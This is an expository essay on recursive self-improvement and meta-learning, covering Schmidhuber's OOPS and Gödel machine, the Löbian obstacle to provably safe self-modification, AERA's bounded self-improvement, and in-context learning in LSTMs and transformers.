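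OOPS runs the beginning of a program before choosing the rest, so the beginning can influence how the search continues. Some instructions change the probabilities of later instructions. One of them, *boostq*, makes all the instructions in a chosen frozen program more likely. OOPS therefore searches for solutions and ways of searching at the same time. If the program fails, OOPS restores the old probabilities, so a better way of searching lasts only as part of a program that solves the tasks. OOPS can't change the even split, the rule for sharing time, or the test for success.

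### What "optimal" means for OOPS

Schmidhuber calls a search "bias-optimal" if it spends no more time on any program than the program's initial probability justifies. If a solution takes 1,000 steps to run and has a probability of one in a million, a bias-optimal search finds it within one billion steps (1,000 × 1,000,000).

By Schmidhuber's count, OOPS needs at most eight times as long. It loses a factor of 2 by dividing its time between two searches, another by repeatedly doubling its time limit, and a third by restoring the memory after failures. (The doubling can cost a factor of 4 if one includes the earlier rounds, as in plain Levin search, so 16 is a safer figure.)

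This guarantee takes the initial probabilities as given. If the only solution has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a bias-optimal search may still need 10³⁰ times the solution's running time. Schmidhuber imagined running OOPS on a computer with the mass of the sun, operating at the physical limits of computation. In one minute it might find a solution that required 200 further bits of code and ran for 10²⁰ steps. He expected solutions that required 300 further bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

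The user also has to choose the tasks and their order, because OOPS doesn't generate easier practice tasks for itself. A bad series can take longer than the final task would have taken alone. The guarantee also requires an environment that OOPS can reset, so it can apply to a simulated robot arm but not a real one.

### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of *n* disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and over a billion for 30. A short recursive program solves the puzzle for any number of disks by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest to the third peg, and then moving the others on top of it.

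Schmidhuber gave OOPS 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of the pegs. OOPS ran for a week on an ordinary PC without getting beyond three disks. He then trained it first on an easier problem that also has a recursive solution, which was to write *n* 1s followed by *n* 2s for a given *n*. Each problem had 30 tasks, and the program for each task had to handle all smaller values of *n* too.

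| Task | Total steps so far | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1s and 2s, *n* = 1 | 480,000 | A new program |
| *n* = 2 to 5 | 3 billion | Longer and longer extensions of it |
| *n* = 6 | 30.7 billion (0.3 days) | A new recursive program with five instructions |
| *n* = 7 to 30 | 20 milliseconds more | The same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | Less than a millisecond more | One instruction |
| 2 disks | 260 billion (over a day) | A new program |
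| 3 disks | 541 billion (about 3 days) | A new recursive program with ten instructions |
| 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion (about 4 days) | The same program |

Moving disks took up most of the time in the last stage, since the 30-disk puzzle alone required 33 billion steps. Schmidhuber notes that AI planning programs of the time tended to fail above 15 disks, but they searched through sequences of moves rather than programs.

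The ten-instruction program also indicates how much the search for better search methods contributed. Its first three instructions compute the number 2 and apply *boostq* to the second frozen program, the recursive solver for 1s and 2s. The other seven solve the puzzle, using four instructions that are also used in the earlier solver. The opening has a probability of 0.003, but it makes the other seven instructions nearly 700,000 times as likely. The whole program therefore has a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the seven instructions alone. This is a gain of about 2,000 times, so a search that took three days might have taken more than a decade without the opening.

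This is a clearer measure of learned search than the experiments with self-modifying policies, although Schmidhuber calculated the comparison and didn't run it. But he had supplied *boostq* himself and raised its probability in advance, along with the probabilities of the numbers that refer to the puzzle's instructions. He also chose the practice problem after the direct attempt had failed. The general solver for 1s and 2s gained nothing from earlier solutions, so the experiment contains one useful change to the search and no case of one such change helping to find another.

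### From testing to proof

OOPS can test a program and start again, but a reinforcement learner with a single life can't, because fully testing one way of behaving may use up that life. The success-story algorithm dealt with this by judging changes after they were made. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that the learner should prove a change beneficial before making it. A machine can check a finished proof quickly, even if trying out the behaviour would take years.

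A Gödel machine begins with two programs running side by side. One deals with the environment and can use any existing learning method. The other searches for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself. The machine also contains a formula for its goal, or utility, such as the reward it can expect from now until the end of its life at time *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = *E*[Σ *r*(τ) | *s*, *Env*], summed from τ = now to τ = *T*

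Here *s* is the entire contents of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r*(τ) is the reward at time τ, and *E* is the average over the ways the environment might behave. The formula accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because every step of the search reduces the time remaining.

The machine's proofs start from six kinds of axioms:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
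| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | How each step changes the memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Rewards | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | Total reward rises by 3 when the input is 11 |
| Environment | How the surroundings may react | Their behaviour follows some computable probability distribution |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols | The rules for calculating averages |
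| Initial state | The memory at the start, including all the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula above |

The machine's memory thus contains a description of its own software. The description avoids circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

The proof searcher uses Levin search to try programs that write proofs, rather than going through all proofs from shortest to longest. This helps because a short program can write a long proof if the proof has a regular structure. These programs can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or reading the memory, so no invalid step can get into a proof.

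When the machine reads part of its memory, it produces a theorem such as "at time 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001". It can therefore use its observations as theorems, and it can establish what a program outputs by running it. Some parts of the memory change while the machine reads them, so a fixed procedure first checks whether it can read the requested part safely.

### The theorem behind every rewrite

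Along with a proof, the searcher produces a candidate rewrite called *switchprog*, which may replace any of the software. The machine runs *switchprog* only if the proof ends with a "target theorem" of this form:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 1), *Env*(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) ⊕ (*switchbit*(*t*₁) = 0), *Env*(*t*₁)]

*Switchbit* is a bit of memory, and ⊕ means "the same state except for this bit". If the bit is 1 at time *t*₁, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps its present software and continues searching. The theorem therefore states that at *t*₁ the machine can expect more reward if it switches than if it doesn't. The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because the machine needs time to check the theorem and set the bit.

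Schmidhuber argues that any rewrite that passes this test is globally optimal, because the right-hand side includes everything the machine might gain by waiting, such as the benefit of better rewrites it would find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false.

Suppose the machine earns 1 unit of reward per step and has 1,000 steps left. Rewrite A would raise its reward to 2 per step but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 2,000. If the machine waits, it will find and adopt rewrite B, which earns 3 per step, after 100 steps, for a total of 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. Waiting earns more, so the target theorem for A is false. If A kept the proof searcher, the machine would earn 200 in the first 100 steps and 2,700 after switching to B. This total of 2,900 is more than it would earn by waiting, so the target theorem for this version of A is true.

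"Globally optimal" means only that the rewrite is better than waiting, given the machine's goal, axioms and present searcher. A machine with a poor searcher would gain little by waiting. Schmidhuber's argument also works only if the target theorems that the machine proves are true. He assumes only that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still imply something false about the environment.

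Schmidhuber stresses that a rewrite can change any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher, the axioms and even the goal, though the machine can adopt a new goal only if doing so is better by the standard of the old one. The machine can also improve its hardware. For example, a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster computers. But it must justify at least its first rewrite using the original axioms and proof checker.

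### Two small rewrites

Schmidhuber describes an environment in which pressing a lever repeatedly earns the most reward. The machine starts with AIXI(*t*,*l*) as its problem solver, a general method by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that needs a long set-up phase before it can act.

Suppose the machine runs for 10,000 steps, each press of the lever takes one step and earns a reward of 1, and the axioms state that no step can earn more. At step 100 it evaluates a rewrite that would press the lever for all remaining steps. Switching earns 9,900, while not switching requires at least one more step of set-up and so earns at most 9,899. This proves the target theorem without analyzing what the machine might find by waiting. The rewrite may also delete the proof searcher, and Schmidhuber accepts that some "uninteresting environments" reward a machine for "becoming dumb".

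In his other example, which is closer to recursive self-improvement, a rewrite makes one subroutine of the proof searcher twice as fast. If the subroutine takes 1,000 steps and runs a million times during the machine's life, the rewrite saves 500 million steps, and making the change may take only a few thousand. Schmidhuber says that it may be easy to prove such a rewrite worthwhile, because the machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. But finding new rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, and the machine would have to prove that too, which is harder than it looks.

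### Improvements that are unprovable or too expensive to prove

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some beneficial rewrites may therefore be impossible to prove useful, and Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore them. He replies that "humans cannot do much either" in such cases.

This reply is weak, because people adopt many improvements after testing them, without proof. Bengio, for example, couldn't prove that a learned rule would work on new functions, so he tried it. Schmidhuber's better answer is that the axioms of probability let the machine prove that a rewrite has a higher *expected* reward given its observations so far. Such a proof is still only as reliable as its assumptions about the environment, and it may require a very large calculation.

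A machine with a limited lifetime also misses improvements whose proofs it can't find in time. Schmidhuber answered that automated proof search had already contributed to important results, such as the four colour theorem, and that people also find some proofs hard. AI systems have since become far better at proving theorems, which weakens the objection. However, a Gödel machine has to prove statements about a large program while it runs, and about the program's effects on the outside world.

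Another problem is the constant factor that asymptotic notation ignores. The notation describes only how running time grows with the size of a problem, and by that measure the machine's first proof searcher is as fast as the best program for writing the required proofs. But as in any Levin search, the ignored factor is about one divided by that program's probability.

In a language with 73 equally likely instructions, as many as OOPS had, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10³⁷. A computer running a billion billion steps per second would take about 600 billion years to complete 2 × 10³⁷ steps. Hutter's search method reduces the constant factor almost to 1, but adds a fixed amount of computation that may be just as large.

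Schmidhuber criticises Levin's and Hutter's methods for constants that typically exceed 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He argues that the Gödel machine has an advantage because it can reduce its constants by rewriting its searcher. But it has to find the first such rewrite with the original searcher, before its constants have been reduced. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should add as axioms so that the first searcher doesn't have to prove them.

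### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, raised a problem that even unlimited computing power wouldn't solve. They worked through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI. They favoured something like proof for the riskiest self-modifications, because each modification that is only tested carries a separate chance of disaster. If that chance is 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 modifications is 63%. With proofs, the main risk is that the axioms are false, and this risk doesn't grow with the number of modifications.

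Suppose a machine that acts only on proofs is evaluating a successor that does the same. The simplest way to justify the successor would be the general principle that if its axioms prove a statement *X*, then *X* is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system of the usual kind can prove this principle about its own axioms, for a given *X*, only if it can already prove *X*.

When *X* is "0 = 1", the principle says that if the axioms prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the principle implies that the axioms never prove it, which means they are consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so a machine can't use the general principle to approve a successor with the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

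Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through the problem in a simple model where an agent departs from its default action only if it has proved that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose the agent could prove the general principle for a successor with the same axioms and its own default action. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, whatever that default is.

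Adding the principle as an extra axiom leads to contradictions, and Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent must press a button once but may do so at any time. If it waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step. It can prove that waiting is safe, because at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, and what it proves is true. It waits, and the same proof works at every later step, so it never presses the button. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a method that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to have almost the same fault.

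One partial solution is to give each successor weaker axioms. If system 7 can prove that system 6 is reliable, and so on down to system 0, an agent that starts with system 7 can justify only seven rewrites. A more promising result by Fallenstein provides an endless sequence of systems, each of which can justify the next. It covers only statements of a restricted form, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world" in a computable environment. Fallenstein and Soares still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

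Later proposals include "logical inductors", which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and proofs that cover only a fixed number of steps. According to the lecture note *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, these limited proofs avoid the self-reference but fail when a problem requires deep reasoning.

### Whether the obstacle applies to Schmidhuber's design

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is reliable. The machine also has to prove that switching is *strictly* better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms can prove anything, so the unchanged machine might happen to "prove" that it should adopt the best possible policy. No rewrite can beat that policy, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than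 its default.

The 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper doesn't mention Löb's theorem. It argues that undecidability isn't a problem because the machine ignores improvements it can't prove, and that a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the current rewrite makes possible. Both points are compatible with the objection. Schmidhuber's theorem concerns the quality of rewrites that the machine has proved beneficial, whereas Fallenstein and Soares doubt that the machine could prove many rewrites beneficial.

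Their conclusion is too sweeping, though, because it doesn't apply to the lever rewrite. Even the best possible policy can't earn more than 9,899 after another step of set-up, and pressing a lever requires no further proofs, so the machine can justify that rewrite without establishing that its axioms are consistent. But if the axioms were inconsistent, a faster proof searcher might only lead to a disastrous rewrite sooner. The obstacle therefore seems to matter most for changes to the proof searcher, the changes that would make the improvement recursive.

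A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* questioned whether the problem matters for real AI systems, arguing that AI could take so many forms that work on one formal model would probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff justify the work by comparing it to chess. They acknowledge that a method for perfect play with unlimited computing power is very far from a practical chess computer, but argue that someone who can't describe even that method isn't ready to build one.

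### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about it for MIRI in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The planned system had a solver for the tasks, a searcher for provably good modifications, and a scheduler that divided time between them. The searcher could modify all three.

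Steunebrink first built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, its variables, and the record of which procedures it is executing. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt itself between any two, so it has about 50 million chances to do so per second on a desktop computer. A program can easily cripple itself by changing its own code or state, but it can't crash the underlying system.

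In theory, earlier languages of this kind had an endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of saved states, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow". Schmidhuber had similarly reduced a hierarchy of learning levels to one in 1987.

By October 2013, Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved. He was still writing a description of how Sleight code runs in a form the program could use, which corresponds to the hardware axioms. Existing theorem provers treat what they analyse as fixed, and it was unclear how they would handle a running program that contained the prover itself. He also listed Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. He wasn't optimistic that someone could start a Gödel machine and just wait for results, and thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat as they raise children, with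 tests and corrections.

Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later outlined Holon, a system meant to determine whether desired properties are preserved when it combines parts into a whole. No full implementation of the Gödel machine is known as of December 2026. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber (2026), calls its self-modifying coding agent an approximation of the Gödel machine. The agent relies on benchmark results instead of proofs.

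### Bounded self-improvement from experience

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also worked on a project that gave up on both proof and optimality. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) assumed that a real system never has enough knowledge, time or memory, so it can only do its best with what it has. Their architecture, AERA, starts with a small amount of code from its designers and adds to it through experience.

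AERA stores its knowledge in many small models, each linking a cause to an effect. For example, one model might link pushing a cup to the cup moving. If AERA observes a push, the model predicts movement within a certain time. If AERA has the goal of moving the cup, the same model produces the subgoal of pushing it. AERA records whether each prediction comes true, runs reliable models more often, and eventually deletes those that perform badly. It can detect a wrong model as soon as the model's prediction fails, so credit assignment is much faster than for a Gödel machine's rewrite or a change under the success-story algorithm. But an accurate prediction may still be useless for AERA's goals, so AERA also estimates which predictions and goals should get its limited computing time.

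AERA improves itself by applying the same process to its own operation. It stores records of which models ran and how late its work was in the same form as its observations of the outside world, so it can learn to predict its own behaviour. A second copy of AERA can also use such records to adjust the first. Better models help AERA direct its attention to relevant events, which helps it learn better models.

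AERA's designers prevented it from rewriting the program that runs its models or the part that manages its motivations, since a system that could change that second part might override the designers' constraints. Lenat had protected part of EURISKO for a similar reason. Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype learned by observation to take part in real-time dialogue with people, using several kinds of input. This is evidence that its models improved with experience. Showing that the improvement was recursive would also require comparing how quickly AERA learned a new task with and without the models of its own operation.

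## Learning algorithms that run inside a network's activity (2001–2026)

Schmidhuber's 1993 network had special units for reading and changing its own weights. In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell trained networks that learned new tasks without such units. They first used gradient descent to adjust the weights slowly over many tasks. They then froze the weights, and the networks learned each new task through changes in the activity of their units. Earlier researchers had mostly evolved their learning rules, which takes too much computation for networks with thousands of weights.

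### How fixed weights can learn

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the principle with a single connection. A learning rule might raise the connection's weight from 0.5 to 0.9. An engineer could replace the weight with a signal of 0.5 that circulates in a loop, and add a unit that multiplies the input by this signal. Other added units calculate the change of 0.4 and add it to the signal. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, but the learning rule is now in the fixed weights of the added units instead of a separate program.

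Younger and colleagues concluded that any recurrent network contains some learning algorithm. A network with random weights is "simply a very inefficient learning machine", and gradient descent on its weights can make it more efficient, given the right training data. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained a network on sequences of examples, with a different function for each sequence. At each step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and had to produce the answer to the new input. If it had been given the current answer, it could have copied it. Training penalised every error, including those at the start of a sequence, so gradient descent favoured weights that led to fast learning.

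The type of network mattered too. The order of the examples makes no difference to which function produced them, so an example from 50 steps ago is as informative as the latest one. In most recurrent networks, however, old signals fade. Hochreiter and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published in 1997. Its memory cells have loops with a weight of exactly 1, which preserve a stored value, and gates that control when new information enters. On the 14 linearly separable logic functions of two inputs, the LSTM's mean squared error on test sequences was 0.038. Three other set-ups failed, and the only one with a reported error had 0.21, when always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. (One of the three could trace errors back only two steps, so it had little chance.)

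The LSTM then learned to learn all 16 logic functions, including XOR, from about six to ten examples each, whereas Bengio's networks had trained on 800 per function. The LSTM's learning was close to the fastest possible, because random inputs take about eight draws on average to include all four possible pairs.

The hardest task used quadratic functions of two inputs:

*y* = *ax*₁² + *bx*₂² + *cx*₁*x*₂ + *dx*₁ + *ex*₂ + *f*

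Hochreiter and colleagues chose each quadratic function's six coefficients at random between −1 and 1 and scaled the results to lie between 0.2 and 0.8. After training on 128 such functions, a network with 5,373 weights could learn a new one from about 35 examples. The researchers knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. But if a function is known to be quadratic, six well-placed examples without noise are enough to solve for its coefficients exactly. The network had in effect learned during training that the functions were quadratic. That training took 25,000 passes through sequences of at least 100 examples per function, or at least 320 million examples in total.

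Younger and colleagues also examined what the memory cells stored. The network trained on logic functions used four cells as a binary code for the 16 functions, so it was identifying a familiar function rather than learning a new one. A network trained on functions with three adjustable numbers stored three continuous values. The quadratic network also produced a signal that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples seen. Younger and colleagues think this signal gave early errors more influence. Gradient descent had apparently found something like a learning rate that falls over time, which is common in algorithms designed by people.

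### Feeding back the reward

In November 2016, two groups extended this approach to reinforcement learning by feeding the network its last action and the resulting reward instead of the correct answer. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained the network on "trials", each consisting of several episodes in one environment, such as two attempts at the same maze. The network's internal state carries over from the first attempt to the second, but resets for the next maze. A standard RL algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward for the trial, which exploring during the first attempt can raise by shortening the second. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) at DeepMind used the same arrangement but called the whole trial an episode.

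Both groups began with bandit problems, in which a player chooses between the "arms" of a slot machine without knowing how often each pays out. In one of Wang and colleagues' versions, one arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1, and either arm is equally likely to be the good one. A single unit with state *h* would be enough to learn which:

*h* ← *h* + *a*(2*r* − 1)

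Here *a* is 1 if the last action was "left" and −1 if it was "right", and *r* is the reward, 1 or 0. The network pulls the left arm if *h* is positive, the right arm if it is negative, and either one if it is zero. Suppose the right arm is the good one:

| Pull | *h* before | Action | Reward | *h* after | Probability that the right arm is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | Left | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
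| 2 | −1 | Right | 1 | −2 | 0.988 |
| 3 | −2 | Right | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | −1 | Right | 1 | −2 | 0.988 |

Each result is nine times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the odds that the left arm is better are exactly 9^*h* to 1. The network's expected reward rises from 0.5 on the first pull to 0.82 on the second, although its weights never change. When *h* returns to zero for the next machine, the network can learn to prefer the left arm just as easily with the same weights.

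Wang and colleagues' network had 48 LSTM units, and training determined how it used them. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), if this kind of training reaches its optimum, the network behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy, which is the best possible given how likely each kind of task is.

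The learned algorithm depends on the training tasks. In the example, a failure on the left arm counts in favour of the right arm, which would be a mistake if the arms were independent. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones, and networks trained on independent arms failed to exploit the link when the arms were linked.

In another experiment, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the others gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which arm gave 5. With five pulls, trying the ten arms one by one yields an average total reward of 11, while starting with the eleventh yields 20.55. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the best arm. Thompson sampling, a standard method, searched the arms instead.

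### Comparisons with hand-designed algorithms

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several methods on bandits with independent arms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest value. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The Gittins index is optimal for an endless series in which later rewards count for less, so another method can slightly beat it over a fixed number of pulls. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

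| | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

Duan and colleagues made the comparison fair to the older methods by tuning those methods' settings and supplying the Gittins and Thompson methods with the distribution of payout probabilities. But RL² had up to 250 million practice pulls before the test. Wang and colleagues also found that their network beat UCB and Thompson sampling on two independent arms but did worse than the Gittins index. They reported the average of the best five of 100 training settings, chosen on separate test bandits.

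RL² did worse than the Gittins method on bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched that method's performance. The network could therefore run a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

RL² also worked in mazes shown to the agent as first-person images. After training on 1,000 small mazes, the average length of its successful paths in new mazes fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second, but didn't improve further over the next three. Sometimes the agent failed to retain the target's location and started exploring again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between runs.

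Wang and colleagues tested whether a network could adjust how fast it learned, using bandit tasks whose payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. A model with a separate learning rate for each kind of episode fitted the network's choices better than a model with a single rate, and the estimated rate was higher when the probabilities changed quickly. The RL algorithm that had trained the weights used a fixed learning rate during the task.

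*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the path from such systems to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a later meta-trained agent for simulated 3D worlds.

### In-context learning in transformers

A recurrent network has to fit everything it has learned about a task into a state of fixed size. The transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, instead keeps information about every item in its input, or context. For each item it computes a "key", a "value" and a "query". It compares the query of the current item with the keys of the others and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. (Without a normalising step called softmax, this is equivalent to writing outer products into fast weights.)

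In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3, a large transformer trained to predict the next word in text, could pick up tasks from examples in its context, an ability called in-context learning. Given the pairs "sea, mer" and "dog, chien", followed by "cat", such a model can continue with "chat" without changing its weights. GPT-3 had not trained on a series of separate tasks, as the networks of 2001 and 2016 had, but predicting text often requires picking up a pattern from earlier in a passage.

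von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of attention without softmax can reproduce one step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict *y* for *x* = 3. Gradient descent could fit the formula *y* = *wx*, starting from *w* = 0. With a step size of 0.4, the change in *w* is the average of *xy* times 0.4, or (2 + 8)/2 × 0.4 = 2, so the prediction is 6. Attention can use each *x* as a key, each *y* as a value and 3 as the query. It multiplies each value by the match between key and query, giving 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. Multiplying by 0.4/2 again gives 6, without any *w*.

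Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such layers on random linear problems with ten examples each. A single trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale. Several layers together did better than plain gradient descent because they also corrected for how steeply the error curves in different directions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that instead of gradient descent, transformers learn a method that uses this curvature and converges faster. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

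Transformers can implement gradient descent, but ordinary language models may not do so. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, which is far from true of real models. They also compared in-context learning with gradient descent in Meta's language model LLaMa-7B. The order of the examples affected the model's in-context predictions, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. This doesn't rule out gradient descent that processes one example at a time, but in-context learning and gradient descent also changed the model's predictions in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence of the two remains an open hypothesis.

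Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general equivalence between adding context and changing weights. In a transformer, attention passes its output to an ordinary network with its own weights. Suppose attention produces 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next weight is 4. The result with the context is 12, exactly what the network would produce without the context if the weight were 6. For whole matrices, the equivalent change is a single outer product. Adding context items one at a time gives a series of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent.

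This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can take this form, and that theirs exists even for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The equivalent weight change also depends on the question, so it doesn't produce a single revised model for every question. Their experiments on linear functions provide some further evidence that the changes track those of real training.

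*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops another account, in which the model uses the examples and what it learned in training to infer which task it faces. The model's error then has two parts: its distance from the best possible predictor, and the remaining uncertainty about the task, which shrinks as the context grows. This Bayesian account can be compatible with the others. In the bandit example, adding or subtracting 1 is a simple learning rule that also computes the Bayesian odds exactly.

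### From memorising to general learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) investigated when training produces an algorithm that can learn unfamiliar tasks, and when it produces a much less useful one that can only identify familiar tasks. They made new tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by randomly mixing the pixels of every image and shuffling the ten labels. Each random transformation defined one task. The transformer saw a series of images, each with the correct label of the previous one, a setup similar to the one used in 2001.

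Its behaviour depended on the number of training tasks:

| Training tasks | Behaviour | Improves with more examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few | Memorises every task | On no task |
| More | Identifies which training task it faces | On training tasks only |
| At least 8,192, with a large enough model | Learns in general | On new tasks and new datasets too |

The 2001 network with a binary code for 16 logic functions belongs in the middle row. A general learner trained only on transformed digits classified 62% of clothing images correctly after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a network updated by gradient descent after each example. On CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs, the transformer reached only 19%, when guessing would give 10%. It reached about 45% with image features from a separate pretrained network.

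An LSTM trained in the same way scored 25% on new digit tasks, against the transformer's 74%. Kirsch and colleagues varied the sizes of several architectures and found that the size of the memory available during a task predicted learning ability better than the number of weights did. This makes sense if the memory has to hold everything learned so far. An LSTM's memory is its fixed-size state, while a transformer's grows with the number of examples.

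Performance often barely improved for tens of thousands of training steps, then rose suddenly. Kirsch and colleagues could avoid this delay by using the same label order for some of the tasks in each batch. The network first memorised these easy tasks and then went on to general learning.

Training a network on more tasks can favour general learning over memorisation. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that largely separate parts of a small transformer memorise and generalise, and that the outcome depends on which part learns faster. A network may also generalise because it lacks the capacity to memorise all the tasks, but that was not the cause they found.

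In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both causes. They trained a two-layer transformer on random sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. The network can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols have followed the current one, which works for any sequence. It can instead identify which set of probabilities from training produced the sequence and recall that set, which takes fewer symbols but fails on a new set.

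When training used few sets of probabilities, the network memorised them. When it used very many, the network learned to count and kept doing so, apparently because it couldn't reliably store and retrieve so many sets. With an intermediate number, it first learned to count, then switched to memorising as training continued. The outer loop rewards performance on the training tasks, so it can replace a general learning algorithm with a narrower one that does better on them.

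### Why the improvement is not recursive

During a task, these networks can change only their activity, and no separate procedure tests whether a change helps. The weights, and with them the learned algorithm, stay fixed. During training, an outer loop written by people adjusts the weights based on error or reward on tasks that people chose. Hochreiter and colleagues state that this supervisory procedure "is fixed". Duan and colleagues traced RL²'s weakness to the outer loop, which only they could replace, and becoming good at bandit problems had not made the network any better at training its successor.

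The network also loses what it learns in context when its state resets or the context ends. An agent that has just learned its thousandth maze therefore starts the next one with the same knowledge and learning algorithm it had for the first. Saving the state would preserve the knowledge, but it wouldn't improve how the outer loop trains the weights.

In principle, recursion could still occur within one long context. Wang and colleagues' network already adjusted its learning rate during a task, and a large enough recurrent network can imitate any computer program, including one that keeps rewriting its own learning procedure. An experimenter could test for this by giving a network many unfamiliar tasks without resetting its state and measuring whether it learns the later ones faster. The experiments of 2001 and 2016 couldn't show this effect because they reset the state between tasks.

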